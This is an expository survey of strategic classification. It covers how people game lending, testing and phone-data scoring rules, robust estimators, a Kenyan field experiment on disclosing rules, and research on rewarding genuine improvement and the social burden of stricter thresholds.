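A robust rule fits past behaviour worse than a standard one, and on fresh data it keeps looking as if it could be improved. The lender from the muddled-information example, half of whose applicants have three times the gaming ability of the rest, shows why. Suppose the outcome is 2x plus noise that no rule can predict. If the lender uses a weight β and sets the intercept to absorb the average shift, its mean squared error, on top of the noise, is

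(2 − β)² + β⁴/16

Here (2 − β)² is the loss from giving natural values too little weight, and β⁴/16 is the error from unequal gaming. That error grows quickly with β because a larger weight leads to more gaming and also makes the gamed values count for more.

A weight of 2 fits the old data perfectly but produces an error of 1 once applicants respond to it. The error after they respond is lowest, at 0.56, when the weight is 1.54. If an analyst then refits the model to the records collected under 1.54, the best weight is 1.74, which appears to reduce the error to 0.52. But once applicants learn of the new weight and respond to it, the error is 0.64.

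The analyst's mistake is to treat the applicants' behaviour as fixed while changing the weight they respond to. Refitting leaves the weight unchanged only at about 1.69, where the error is 0.61. To get an error of 0.56, the lender has to keep to a weight that refitting to the latest data would always raise, which is why economists say that the lender gains from commitment. The difference between the two errors is modest in this example, and a weight of 1.69 already gives most of the improvement over the original weight of 2.

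In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik use the term "flattening" for this optimal reduction below the stable weight. In their slides, they list Google's search results, Amazon's product rankings and government targeting as cases where a designer could commit to it. They treat credit scores and college admission tests differently, because competing lenders or colleges use the same scores, and the market settles on whatever weight is most accurate given current behaviour. A lender that underweighted the score would misjudge some borrowers whom its rivals judged correctly, so flattening would require government policy or collusion among the score's users.

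A rule that is robust to manipulation can fit old data much worse than ordinary least squares does. Björkegren and colleagues ran a three-feature simulation designed to make manipulation very harmful. Least squares had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and 4,198 once people responded, and repeated retraining swung between bad sets of weights. The robust rule's error was 7.27 on the training data and 6.86 in use, so anyone who compared the two rules only on old data would choose the wrong one.

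### The rules in use

In the final eight weeks, the app told participants that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high-income earners. The experiment randomized whether each person faced a standard or a robust rule, and whether that rule was secret or disclosed. Participants with a secret rule knew only the trait and the maximum reward. Those with a disclosed rule also got the formula in words (how many shillings they would lose for every ten texts and gain for every ten calls) and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn.

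Across all the rules, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rule was disclosed, compared with 39 percent when it was secret. Few of these changes were individually statistically significant. Participants who had to guess what a high earner's phone looks like mostly guessed wrong.

The researchers measured error as the root mean squared difference between what the app paid and what it would have paid based on the true trait. The average errors across all traits, in dollars, are as follows.

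| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from control weeks, nobody gaming | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| Predicted by the fitted model, rule disclosed | 7.81 | 4.03 |
| Measured, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its measured error by 23 percent. Disclosing the rule and switching to the robust one at the same time would have raised error from 3.78 to 4.13, or 9.3 percent. Both increases are relative to the standard rule's error when it was secret. Relative to its own error under secrecy, the robust rule's error rose about 11 percent. The standard errors are 5.9 percentage points for the 23 percent increase and 4.2 for the 9.3 percent increase, so the true increases could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 34 percent and from 1 to 18 percent, respectively. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues had reported the same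 23 percent for the standard rule and about 8 percent for the robust one.

With disclosure, the robust rule's error was 51 cents lower than the standard rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents, based on fewer than 100 person-weeks per rule, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). With secrecy, the robust rule's error was 7 cents lower (p = 0.089), so the experiment detected no harm from its poorer fit to the control weeks.

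A check in the 2026 appendix gives less support to the 23 percent figure. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison without participants who had earlier helped to measure the cost of the same behaviours that a rule later used to assess them. Under disclosure, the robust rule still had a lower error than the standard one, 4.11 against 4.68. But the standard rule's error under secrecy was 5.12, higher than under disclosure, so this sample shows no loss from disclosure. The standard error of the 5.12 is 0.45, five times that in the full sample. The pooled figures are averages over rules, so a rule left with few participants can distort them, which may have happened here. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is therefore better established than the size of the disclosure loss.

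The researchers wanted traits that were easy to explain, reasonably predictable and ethically harmless (they left out gambling), and for which the standard and robust rules differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this last criterion tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation, so a deployer who picked a prediction task at random might see a smaller difference between the rules.

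### What the fitted model got right

The model predicted that disclosure would more than double the standard rule's error, to 7.81, but the measured error was 4.64. For the robust rule, it predicted 4.03, close to the measured 4.13. The model was therefore useful for ranking rules, but it greatly overestimated the error of the one that was easy to game.

In their 2025 manuscript, Björkegren and colleagues point out that the model could have forecast the loss from disclosing a robust rule before anyone disclosed it, since it predicts a loss of 9.8 percent and the measured loss was 9.3 percent. That agreement depends on estimates of manipulation costs that they revised after the experiment, when they found that their search had stopped at a local optimum. Predictions in the appendix, based on the estimates they used at the time of the experiment, imply a loss of only about 4 percent. The revision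 changed the rules' weights little, and the median rule that participants faced had 90 percent of the final version's predicted improvement. The final rules have a lower predicted error under disclosure, 3.60, but nobody has tested them on people.

Variation in people's ability to game the rules mattered more than their average response. When the researchers left out this variation, so that the model predicted only average shifts, it ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as if it had assumed that nobody would respond. With roughly the right amount of variation, it ranked disclosed rules almost as well as old data ranked secret ones. This fits the theory of muddled information, and it led Björkegren and colleagues to suggest that cost estimates need not be precise, as long as they keep the rule away from weights that would lead to a lot of uneven gaming.

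A much cruder method does nearly as well as the robust rule in one of their comparisons. They ran LASSO on only the behaviours with above-median manipulation costs and predicted the error under disclosure. For income, the predicted error was $3.876 with plain LASSO, $3.602 with the restricted version and $3.591 with the robust rule, so dropping the half of the features that were easier to manipulate achieved almost all of the gain. But for intelligence, the restriction made LASSO slightly worse because it removed useful features. A deployer still needs a rough ranking of costs to use this method, but perhaps not a cost matrix.

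### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

Few deployers can pay 1,557 people for months, so the researchers tried a survey instead. They told 158 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 13 experts what a typical Kenyan smartphone owner does in a week, such as sending 55 texts, and asked how many texts that person would send if paid 2 cents for each. One respondent said that if calls paid by the second, he would call a friend and leave the line open all day.

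The survey answers correlated only 0.30 with the experimental costs. Respondents greatly underestimated how easy texting is to manipulate, rating the cost of a sent text at 3.8, compared with 0.035 in the experiment. For the seven behaviours in the fitted income and intelligence rules, the survey costs were all between 3.8 and 5.9, while the experimental costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5.

Yet for income, rules fitted with the survey costs had a predicted error of $3.644 when disclosed, about four-fifths of the way from plain LASSO's error to the robust rule's. For intelligence, using the survey costs made no difference. The poor estimates probably helped with income because the robust estimator behaves much like ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all the weights, when every feature has about the same manipulation cost. The survey may have added little beyond this shrinkage. These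 errors are also only predictions from the experimental model, since no participant faced a rule based on survey costs.

Another variant is meant for lenders who see each applicant once. It can't compare a person's paid week with her control weeks, so it compares people with different random incentives and replaces individual natural behaviour with a common average. To imitate a lender's single observation, Björkegren and colleagues kept one randomly chosen paid week per person, estimated the costs, and repeated this many times. The averaged estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with those from the full data. But averaging over many draws brings back most of the data that each draw left out, and a real lender would have only one draw. The coefficient linking technical skill to gaming ability was −0.083 in the full data but averaged 0.22 over the single draws, with a standard deviation of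 0.98, so one draw may well get its sign wrong.

When a rule is already in force (the brownfield case), its weights have to be varied at random. Suppose a lender's score gives 2 points per weekly call and customers make 12 calls on average. The lender tells a random group that each call now earns 3 points, and that group averages 13 calls. One extra point brings one extra call, so with no points the average would be 10. The estimator makes this correction for every person and behaviour by subtracting the predicted response γC⁻¹β from what the lender observes. The lender has to vary the weight on each feature it uses and announce the change, because customers can't respond to a weight they don't know about.

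The estimate of 10 calls also assumes that the straight line through the results at 2 and 3 points continues back to zero, where the lender has no data. If the first point changes behaviour more than later ones do, natural behaviour is below 10 calls. Björkegren and colleagues warn that, for this reason, this version is more sensitive to the assumed form of the response. A deployer can avoid the problem by measuring natural behaviour before launch, which is the only opportunity to do so.

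Prices can also be used to estimate manipulation costs. For example, network tariffs set the price of an extra call or text, and a model built on tariffs could be updated when they change. Björkegren and colleagues propose this in their 2025 manuscript but do not test it.

### Weak predictions and small payments

Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and in intelligence in this sample, which the researchers attributed to a small, fairly homogeneous group observed for a short time. For intelligence, the correct payment was $10 for people above the median and nothing for the rest, so paying everybody $5 would have an error of $5.00. The final standard and robust rules have predicted errors of $4.97 when nobody games them, so the phone data improves on a flat payment by about 3 cents. The experiment tests how well rules hold up when people respond to them, but it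 doesn't support using phone data to decide who gets money.

The incentives were also small because the score predicted poorly. A standard rule that pays 0.625 cents per call gives 62.5 cents for a hundred extra calls. A score that predicted well would have larger weights, so the robust estimator would have to allow for more gaming but would also have more useful signal to preserve. Its advantage could be larger or smaller as a result.

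Total payments were realistic for the product the app imitated. They averaged around $3.50 to $4 a week in the disclosed condition, compared with $4.80 for a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time. But nobody in the study could earn more than $10 a week, far less than a professional fraudster can make. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg story about one who worked out a lender's approval patterns over several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

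Each offer lasted one week, which left people little time to learn how to game a rule or to tell others. The researchers also ensured that nobody who had seen the disclosed rule for a trait later got a secret rule for the same trait. This kept the comparison clean, but it means the secret condition shows how a rule performs before it leaks. A lender that keeps its rule secret for years may not be as well protected.

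Participants also could not do anything to deserve the reward, because the researchers had fixed each person's income, test score or other trait before the rules went live. Extra phone calls did not change it. The estimator likewise assumes that the outcome, y, stays the same when the features, x, change. Björkegren and colleagues set aside features that affect the outcome. If a lender rewarded saving and its customers became better able to repay as a result, the estimator would treat their extra savings as gaming and could cut the weight that had encouraged them to save.

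## Telling gaming from improvement, and rewarding improvement

The Kenyan estimator leaves out features that affect the outcome, so it doesn't help a lender that wants to encourage its customers to save. To reward improvement, a deployer needs to know what a subject did to change her features, and it can't always tell that from the features themselves. For example, a test score can go up because a student studied or because she cheated.

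Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out which actions a deployer can encourage when it sees only the features. They reject two simpler policies, keeping the rule secret and using a rule whose decisions nobody can influence. Secrecy favours insiders while it lasts, and it tends not to last because people infer the rule from its decisions. A rule whose decisions nobody can influence prevents gaming, but it can't encourage useful effort either.

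### Which effort a rule can reward

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a subject has a fixed budget of effort and divides it among several actions. Feature i then takes the value

Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢxⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the effort she spends on action j, and αⱼᵢ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to feature i. The function fᵢ always increases but may level off. The deployer announces a rule that turns features into a score. The rule must be monotone, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score. The subject then divides her effort to get the highest score.

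Suppose a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour of studying raises both scores by 2. An hour of cheating raises the test score by 3, and an hour of copying answers raises the homework score by 3. If only the test counts, cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2, so the student cheats. If the teacher adds the two scores together, studying earns 4 points an hour and either shortcut earns 3, so the student studies, even though studying is not the quickest way to raise either score. With unequal weights, studying still earns at least as many points as either shortcut if the test makes up between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

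Two measures that are each easy to game can reward honest effort when used together. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a review platform that ranks restaurants by their ratings and by how many people visit. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but improving the restaurant raises both its ratings and its number of visitors.

This works only if the shortcuts are slow enough compared with studying. To match an hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If an hour of studying raised each score by only 1, she could replace it with 40 minutes of shortcuts and use the other 20 to raise her scores further. No monotone rule could then make her study, because she could always get a better grade without it.

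The general test is to find the least total effort, across any mix of actions, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on the desired action does. If that total is less than one unit, no monotone rule can induce the action. Otherwise a linear rule, which adds up the features with fixed weights, can induce it. In that case, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that some set of weights makes the desired action raise the score at least as much per unit of effort as any other action. Because no feature has increasing returns to effort, the action that raises the score most at the margin is also the best choice overall. So if a deployer can't induce an action with a linear rule, a more elaborate monotone rule won't help.

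The same test applies to combinations of actions. The teacher could get the student to cheat by counting only the test, or to copy by counting only homework, but no monotone rule would make her do both, because an hour split evenly between cheating and copying adds 1.5 points to each score, and 45 minutes of studying does the same. A deployer may likewise be able to induce either of two activities it wants, but not both together. Finding the best mix that some rule can induce is NP-hard in general, but manageable if the deployer allows only a few kinds of action.

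These results apply to a single subject, and the deployer must know how her effort affects her features. When effort affects different subjects' features differently, nonlinear rules can outperform linear ones, according to work by Alon and colleagues described in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022). A lender that can only accept or reject applicants also has less freedom than a teacher who awards points. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to accept-or-reject decisions, and to subjects who don't fully know the rule or the effects of their own actions.

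In Ahmadi and colleagues' own model of accept-or-reject decisions, raising a feature by one unit takes a fixed amount of effort, so applicants again put all their effort into the feature that raises their score most for that effort. If raising that feature is an improvement, the lender can use the rule that separates qualified people from unqualified ones. If it is gaming, the lender can raise the threshold by the most that gaming could add to a score. This classifies everyone correctly but gives nobody a reason to improve.

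The lender could instead change the weights. Suppose that surnames in the contact list have a weight of 3 and savings a weight of 2, and that both take the same effort to raise. Applicants will add surnames. If the lender cuts the weight on surnames below 2, they will save instead. But the new weights fit applicants' natural features less well, so the lender misjudges some people who don't change their behavior in response.

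### Why this takes causal knowledge

The discussion so far has assumed that the deployer knows which actions improve the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) argues that finding this out is a large part of the difficulty. It describes a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The company's rule will improve its applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if better engineers simply contribute more, the rule will produce more contributions and no extra skill. The company would see a correlation between skill and contributions in either case.

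Intuition is not a reliable guide to whether an incentive will produce improvement or gaming. Miller and colleagues cite evidence from Gubler and colleagues (2016) suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, though one might expect it to.

They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = E[Y after subjects respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the outcome. If I(f) is positive, they say that the rule incentivises improvement, and if not, that it incentivises gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as incentivising improvement even if many people game it. A rule that nobody responds to would count as incentivising gaming.

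I(f) can also be negative. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's concern about child-welfare risk scores that count a family's past use of food stamps or public housing. Families might avoid these services to keep their scores low, which could leave their children worse off.

Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure that finds a rule with positive I(f) whenever one exists could also be used to discover causes. Suppose an analyst knows which variables are directly linked, but not which one in each pair causes the other. With such a procedure, the analyst can find out as follows.

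1. Take a linked pair, such as contributions and skill, and treat skill as the outcome.
2. Specify costs under which people can change their contributions for free, but would lose more by changing anything else than a good score could give them. Keep a copy of their original contributions, so that a rule can ask for a change that depends on where each person started.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves skill.
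4. If it returns a rule, contributions cause skill. If it reports that no such rule exists, skill causes contributions, because then no change in contributions can affect skill.
5. Repeat this for every linked pair.

Observational data alone generally can't determine the direction of these links, so the procedure also needs something else, such as experiments or prior knowledge.

The proof does not show that rewarding improvement is infeasible. Miller and colleagues write that their results "are not hardness results per se", since analysts can often do causal inference. A lender also needs much less than the procedure provides. One rule for one outcome under its customers' actual costs is enough, and the lender might find it by luck. The proof also assumes that no hidden factor affects several variables at once, and that some change in each cause raises the average of its effect. The second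 assumption fails if, for example, Y is X multiplied by an independent random factor with mean zero, because X then affects Y but changing X never changes the average of Y.

A deployer can also measure improvement without working out what causes what because, as Miller and colleagues point out, I(f) is the treatment effect of exposing people to the rule. A lender could announce the rule to a random half of its customers and compare how well the two halves later repay. It would have to lend to both halves on the same terms, or differences in who got a loan would distort the comparison. This experiment would show whether the rule improves repayment, but not why, or which other rule might work better.

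### Whether to use only causal features

A rule can produce improvement without using any feature that causes the outcome, so the fact that a feature isn't causal isn't enough reason to drop it. Miller and colleagues give an example in which X causes the outcome Y, Y causes Z, and the rule rewards only Z. Subjects respond according to the earlier formula x′ = x + C⁻¹β. Suppose both diagonal entries of C are 1.25 and both off-diagonal entries are −0.75, so that raising X makes it easier to raise Z. If Z has a weight of 1, subjects raise Z by 1.25 and X by 0.75, which raises Y by 0.75.

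A test score is often a feature of this kind. It is an effect of knowledge, not a cause, but learning the material may be the easiest way to raise it. In the classroom example, the test and homework scores are both effects of what the student knows, so a teacher who insisted on causal features could use neither.

In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) argue for basing decisions on causal features. In their example, a lender sees an applicant's income, which affects repayment, and her education, which predicts repayment only because education and repayment both reflect something unobserved, such as socioeconomic status. They prove that, under certain conditions, a rule based only on causal features, such as income in this example, makes no errors once people have responded to it.

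For example, suppose a borrower repays if her income plus the help she can get from her family is at least 10. The lender can't see the help, which is either 0 or 3, so it can't tell whether someone with an income between 7 and 10 will repay. It accepts only incomes of 10 or more. If applicants can raise their incomes by 3, everyone in the uncertain range does so, and they all repay. Those the lender still rejects have incomes below 7 and would have defaulted. The rule also works if applicants are willing to raise their incomes by more than the lender expected. But if they can raise their incomes by only 2, the lender still rejects people with incomes between 7 and 8, including some who would have repaid.

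Góis and colleagues also consider outcomes that depend partly on chance, and models that a lender trains before anyone has responded to them. After people respond, the loss of a model that uses only causal features is bounded, while the loss of one that also uses education can be arbitrarily large. The loss here is cross-entropy, which grows without limit as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, whereas the share of wrong decisions can't exceed 100%. But the causal model can't use the information that education provides about the unobserved factor.

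In one set of simulations, the best classifier put less weight on the non-causal feature as people became able to change their features more, and ignored it only once they could change them enough. If people can't change much, dropping non-causal features may therefore reduce accuracy for no benefit.

Góis and colleagues also claim that causal features can bring the interests of lenders and applicants together. A lender that anticipates how applicants will respond accepts fewer of them, so applicants lose in the short term, and some who were already qualified have to do more to be accepted. But an applicant who games her way into a mortgage may later default and lose her home. If that loss is large enough, she may be better off under a rule that leads her to raise her income first. Góis and colleagues derive how large the loss must be for applicants to gain on average, and confirm the pattern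 in simulations. They tested their theory on synthetic data and on real features combined with simulated outcomes, so its predictions about real borrowers remain untested.

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, show that predicting from causes alone often discards useful information. They recommend a set of features called the stable blanket, which contains the causes of the outcome, the effects of the outcome that subjects can't manipulate directly or indirectly, and the other causes of those effects. For the software company, the result of a well-supervised exam might be an effect of skill that applicants can't fake.

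They prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the causes alone when subjects want the highest score they can get after costs, and also when they want to maximise the deployer's error. If subjects have other aims, the causes alone can predict better. The comparison measures prediction error, not how much subjects improve. A model that relies heavily on the exam might give less weight to the training that builds skill, which would weaken the incentive to train.

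Even the stable blanket can exclude too much. In one of Kühne and colleagues' examples, a feature equals the outcome, except that subjects can act on another feature to make it wrong some of the time. The stable blanket excludes this feature, so the deployer can only predict 50 percent for everybody, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If the feature is wrong 10 percent of the time, a model that uses it has an error of at most 0.09.

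Kühne and colleagues also tested their approach on a light tunnel, a device that shines coloured light past several sensors. The task was to predict a quantity derived from one sensor, while a program chose among up to 49 ways of interfering with two others to push the prediction down. The program succeeded often only against a model that used every feature, and that model did worst when the program had many options. A causal graph drawn from the device's partial documentation implied that only the lamp settings were safe to use. A method that looked for stable relations across three sets of training data kept two further sensors and predicted better. The likely explanation is that the graph left out a hidden factor, such as background light. Relying on the graph would have made the predictions less accurate, even though the device is much simpler than a loan market.

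*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) doesn't distinguish between causal and non-causal features. It assumes that the chance of a good outcome for given features stays the same after people change those features, so someone who acquires the features of a good borrower becomes as likely to repay as one. With a single feature, the best threshold under this assumption lies between the best threshold for people who don't respond and the best threshold for people who only game. The assumption may be roughly right for coursework or professional training, but it is wrong for surnames typed into a contact list. A deployer can't check it on data from before anyone responded.

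A deployer choosing features should therefore ask how people would change each one, as well as whether it causes the outcome, because keeping an easily faked feature encourages gaming and dropping one that people can't fake reduces accuracy unnecessarily. How long an improvement lasts also matters. Kühne and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues on car insurers that monitor customers' driving for a limited period to set premiums. Drivers changed how they drove during that period, which made the insurers' predictions worse. Careful driving prevents accidents, but presumably only while people keep it up.

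### Making improvement the cheaper route

If improvement takes too much effort compared with gaming, a deployer can try to make improvement easier or gaming harder. In the classroom where studying raises each score by only 1 an hour, no monotone rule can induce studying. If free tutoring increased this to 1.5, students would need a full hour of shortcuts to replace an hour of studying, which is just enough for a suitable grading rule to induce studying. Supervision that halved how much an hour of cheating raises the test score would have the same effect.

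A subsidy works in a similar way. If gaming is the cheapest way across the threshold in a single decision, no classifier can make people improve without outside help. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) points to work on subsidies by Jin and colleagues (2022) as one solution. If each point costs 0.8 to gain honestly and 0.7 to fake, a subsidy of just over 0.1 per point makes honest improvement cheaper than faking. But the deployer has to pay it for something that only honest people do, such as attending a course, because people who faked their points would also collect a subsidy paid for points.

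Gaming may also take less effort than improvement but tend to raise scores less, as in the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025). Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to each person. Gaming takes effort equivalent to 0.1 and adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely, while improvement takes effort equivalent to 0.3 and adds between 10 and 20. Someone 1 point short of the threshold will game, because it works nine times out of ten. Someone 5 points short will improve, because gaming would fail half the time and improvement would always work. Someone more than 17 points short will do neither, because the chance of success is too low to justify the effort.

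A stricter threshold can push people from gaming to improvement. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates whether people will game or improve sets a stricter threshold to increase its profit, and that more unqualified people improve as a result. The firm still leaves room for gaming by people who are already qualified but score slightly too low, since it gains from accepting them. A fairness constraint that equalises acceptance rates between two groups may reduce the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm doesn't anticipate how people will respond. These results come from theory and from simulations based on FICO credit-score statistics, and the model assumes that anyone who chooses to improve becomes qualified.

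Repeated assessment helps because knowledge lasts and cheating has to start again each time. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, Harris and colleagues showed that a deployer can induce a wider range of effort over several rounds when improvement carries over and gaming doesn't. In the classroom example, if studying again adds only 1 to each score, but there are two rounds and the student forgets nothing, an hour of studying in the first round adds 1 to each of four scores. If all four count equally, that hour earns 4 points, compared with 3 for an hour of cheating. She still cheats in the last round, because an hour of studying then earns only 2 points.

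*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to a series of increasingly difficult tests. Someone who passes moves up a level and gets a larger reward, someone who fails moves down, and someone with an inconclusive result stays at the same level. The paper shows that if the tests get harder gradually, a person who never games can do better in the long run than one who never improves, even though gaming any one test takes less effort than improving. If the tests are badly chosen, completely unqualified people can reach high levels by gaming. However the tests are chosen, someone who considers only the next one will always game.

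*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* models people who plan ahead and can choose freely between gaming and improving. Let γ be the share of a skill that a person keeps from one period to the next, and β the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. A unit of improvement today leaves her γ fewer units to make next period, so if each unit takes effort c, its long-run effort is (1 − βγ)c. With β, γ and c all at 0.8, this is 0.288. Huang and colleagues prove that if gaming takes less effort per unit than the long-run effort of improving, no series of thresholds can make her improve.

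If gaming is sufficiently harder than improving, the right thresholds can lead people to any level of skill through honest effort alone. The reward for each promotion must also be large enough, and promotion itself must add to skill, for instance because better students get more attention from teachers. Suppose people keep 80 percent of their skill each period and being at the second level adds 1. A skill of 5 maintains itself, since 5 × 0.8 + 1 = 5, so the threshold for the second level should be 5. People would have to keep working just to stay at that level if the threshold were higher. If it were lower, someone just below it could game her way up, and the benefits of promotion would then raise her skill past the threshold.

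Huang and colleagues' model and Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's can give opposite predictions about who games. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, people just below the threshold game and those further away improve. In Huang and colleagues' model, with only two levels and a moderately high threshold, people close to the threshold improve and those further away game. They differ because Huang and colleagues let people game as much as they want, with each point taking the same effort, whereas Alhanouti and Naghizadeh limit how much gaming can add. A deployer would need to know which model describes its subjects better before using either to set a threshold.

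Huang and colleagues simulated a credit-building scheme, using FICO scores for people's starting points and a model for all of their behavior. When improvement cost 0.8 per unit and gaming cost 0.7, the best design had six levels and nobody gamed. When gaming cost 0.4, the best design had two levels and a very high threshold. When improvement cost 1.5 and gaming cost 0.4, even the best design led people to game.

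They also tested what happens if the designer of the six-level scheme misjudges people. Overestimating how much skill people retain by 10 percent led everyone to game by the end and reduced the scheme's value by 82 percent. Overestimating their patience by 10 percent lowered it by 33 percent. Underestimating retention or patience by as much as 30 percent had almost no effect on the scheme's value. Someone designing such a scheme without good data should therefore assume that people forget quickly and care little about later rewards.

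## Setting the threshold and deciding what to disclose

When gaming a model takes less effort than improving and the deployer can't change that, the deployer can still choose how high to set the threshold and how much to tell applicants about it. Both choices affect how many applicants the deployer misjudges and how much effort qualified applicants put into getting accepted.

Suppose a lender's applicants have natural scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant. Raising a score costs 5 per unit and doesn't affect repayment, so no applicant will raise their score by more than 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone with a natural score above 0.3 gets in, and 20 percent of the lender's decisions are wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender accepts exactly the qualified half, because 0.5 is the lowest natural score from which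 reaching 0.7 is worth the cost. But qualified applicants with natural scores between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to pay to get in.

### What accuracy costs qualified people

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. It is the average, over qualified people, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted:

B(f) = E[lowest cost of reaching features that f accepts | Y = 1]

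In the example, a threshold t of at least 0.5 has a social burden of 5(t − 0.5)².

| Threshold | Natural scores accepted | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.3 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.6 | above 0.4 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | above 0.5 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | above 0.6 | 10% | 0.45 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half the errors and adds 0.05 to the burden. Raising it to 0.7 removes the other half but adds another 0.15. A threshold of 0.8 produces more errors and a higher burden than 0.7, so the lender only needs to consider thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7.

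Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off holds in general. Any classifier that is more accurate against gaming than the one that ignores it also has a higher social burden, because the extra accuracy comes from a stricter threshold, which never makes acceptance easier for anyone. The proof assumes that changing features takes effort only if the new features are associated with a higher chance of a good outcome. Applicants then choose the accepted features that take the least effort to reach, so every classifier has the same effect as a threshold on that chance. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, point out that real features are less interchangeable. For example, a student can raise her test score by taking a course but can't change last year's grades.

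The measure includes the cost of being accepted even for people who would decide it wasn't worth it. At a threshold of 0.8, someone at 0.5 adds 1.5 to the total, although the loan is worth only 1 to her. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure to one based on how well off people end up, because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally. They leave out unqualified people because a loan that ends in default may harm the borrower.

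Milli and colleagues argue that many institutions should choose a threshold between the two ends of the range, which were the only options much of the earlier research considered. An aid organisation, for example, must avoid giving its supplies to people who game its criteria, but the people who need help after a disaster may find it very hard to change their features. If applicants learn about a rule slowly, an institution can start at the lower end and raise the threshold over time. A university might also drop a test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and adds little to its predictions.

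A compromise can also be stable. At a threshold of 0.6, everyone with a natural score between 0.4 and 0.6 raises it to exactly 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so the lender would gain nothing by rejecting the whole cluster. The lender has no reason to change any threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, as long as it takes applicants' current behaviour as given. At 0.5 it does, because everyone who has moved up to 0.5 is unqualified. Milli and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, such stable thresholds form a range with the most accurate threshold at the top, so a lender can pick a lower one and impose less of a burden.

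These numbers depend on the price of 5 per unit, which may change as more people game. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) returns to the parents who buy books to impress a school, and notes that books won't stay cheap if every parent buys them. If many applicants claim to be top of their class, the university may also start auditing them. In the lender example, if more gaming raises the price from 5 to 6.25 per unit, applicants can afford to move only 0.16, and a threshold of 0.7 rejects the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.54. A lender that measured the price when few people were gaming could therefore set its threshold too high.

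### When one group pays more

A second group is the same size and has the same natural scores, but raising a score costs its members 10 per unit, so they will raise theirs by at most 0.1. They may lack access to preparation courses, or the same fee may be a greater sacrifice for them. At a threshold of 0.7, the lender rejects those with natural scores between 0.5 and 0.6, who make up a fifth of the group's qualified members. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would admit all of them, but also unqualified members of the first group with natural scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

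Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible single threshold makes only two kinds of error. The lender wrongly accepts people from the low-cost group and wrongly rejects people from the high-cost group, so its errors always favour the people who were already better off. The sensible thresholds lie between the highest scores that a barely qualified member of each group would find worth reaching, which are 0.5 + 1/10 = 0.6 for the high-cost group and 0.5 + 1/5 = 0.7 for the low-cost group. A threshold outside this range makes additional errors and avoids none. A separate threshold for each group would avoid both kinds of error, but Hu and colleagues note that institutions can rarely treat groups differently, especially if the law protects the characteristic that defines them.

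In the example, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 misjudges 5 percent of all applicants, but the social burden at 0.7 is four times what it is at 0.6 in both groups. A lender in this position could choose 0.6 to reduce the burden on applicants without losing any accuracy.

That tie depends on the groups being equal in size and on each further point costing as much as the last. Hu and colleagues consider the case where the cost per point changes steadily and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. With everything else as in the example, they show that if points get more expensive, the most accurate threshold is the highest in the range, which puts all the errors on the high-cost group. If points get cheaper, the most accurate threshold is the lowest. If the cost per point is constant but the low-cost group makes up 90 percent of applicants, a threshold of 0.7 misjudges 1 percent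 of all applicants and a threshold of 0.6 misjudges 9 percent. A lender that only wants to minimise errors would choose 0.7 and reject a fifth of the qualified people in the minority.

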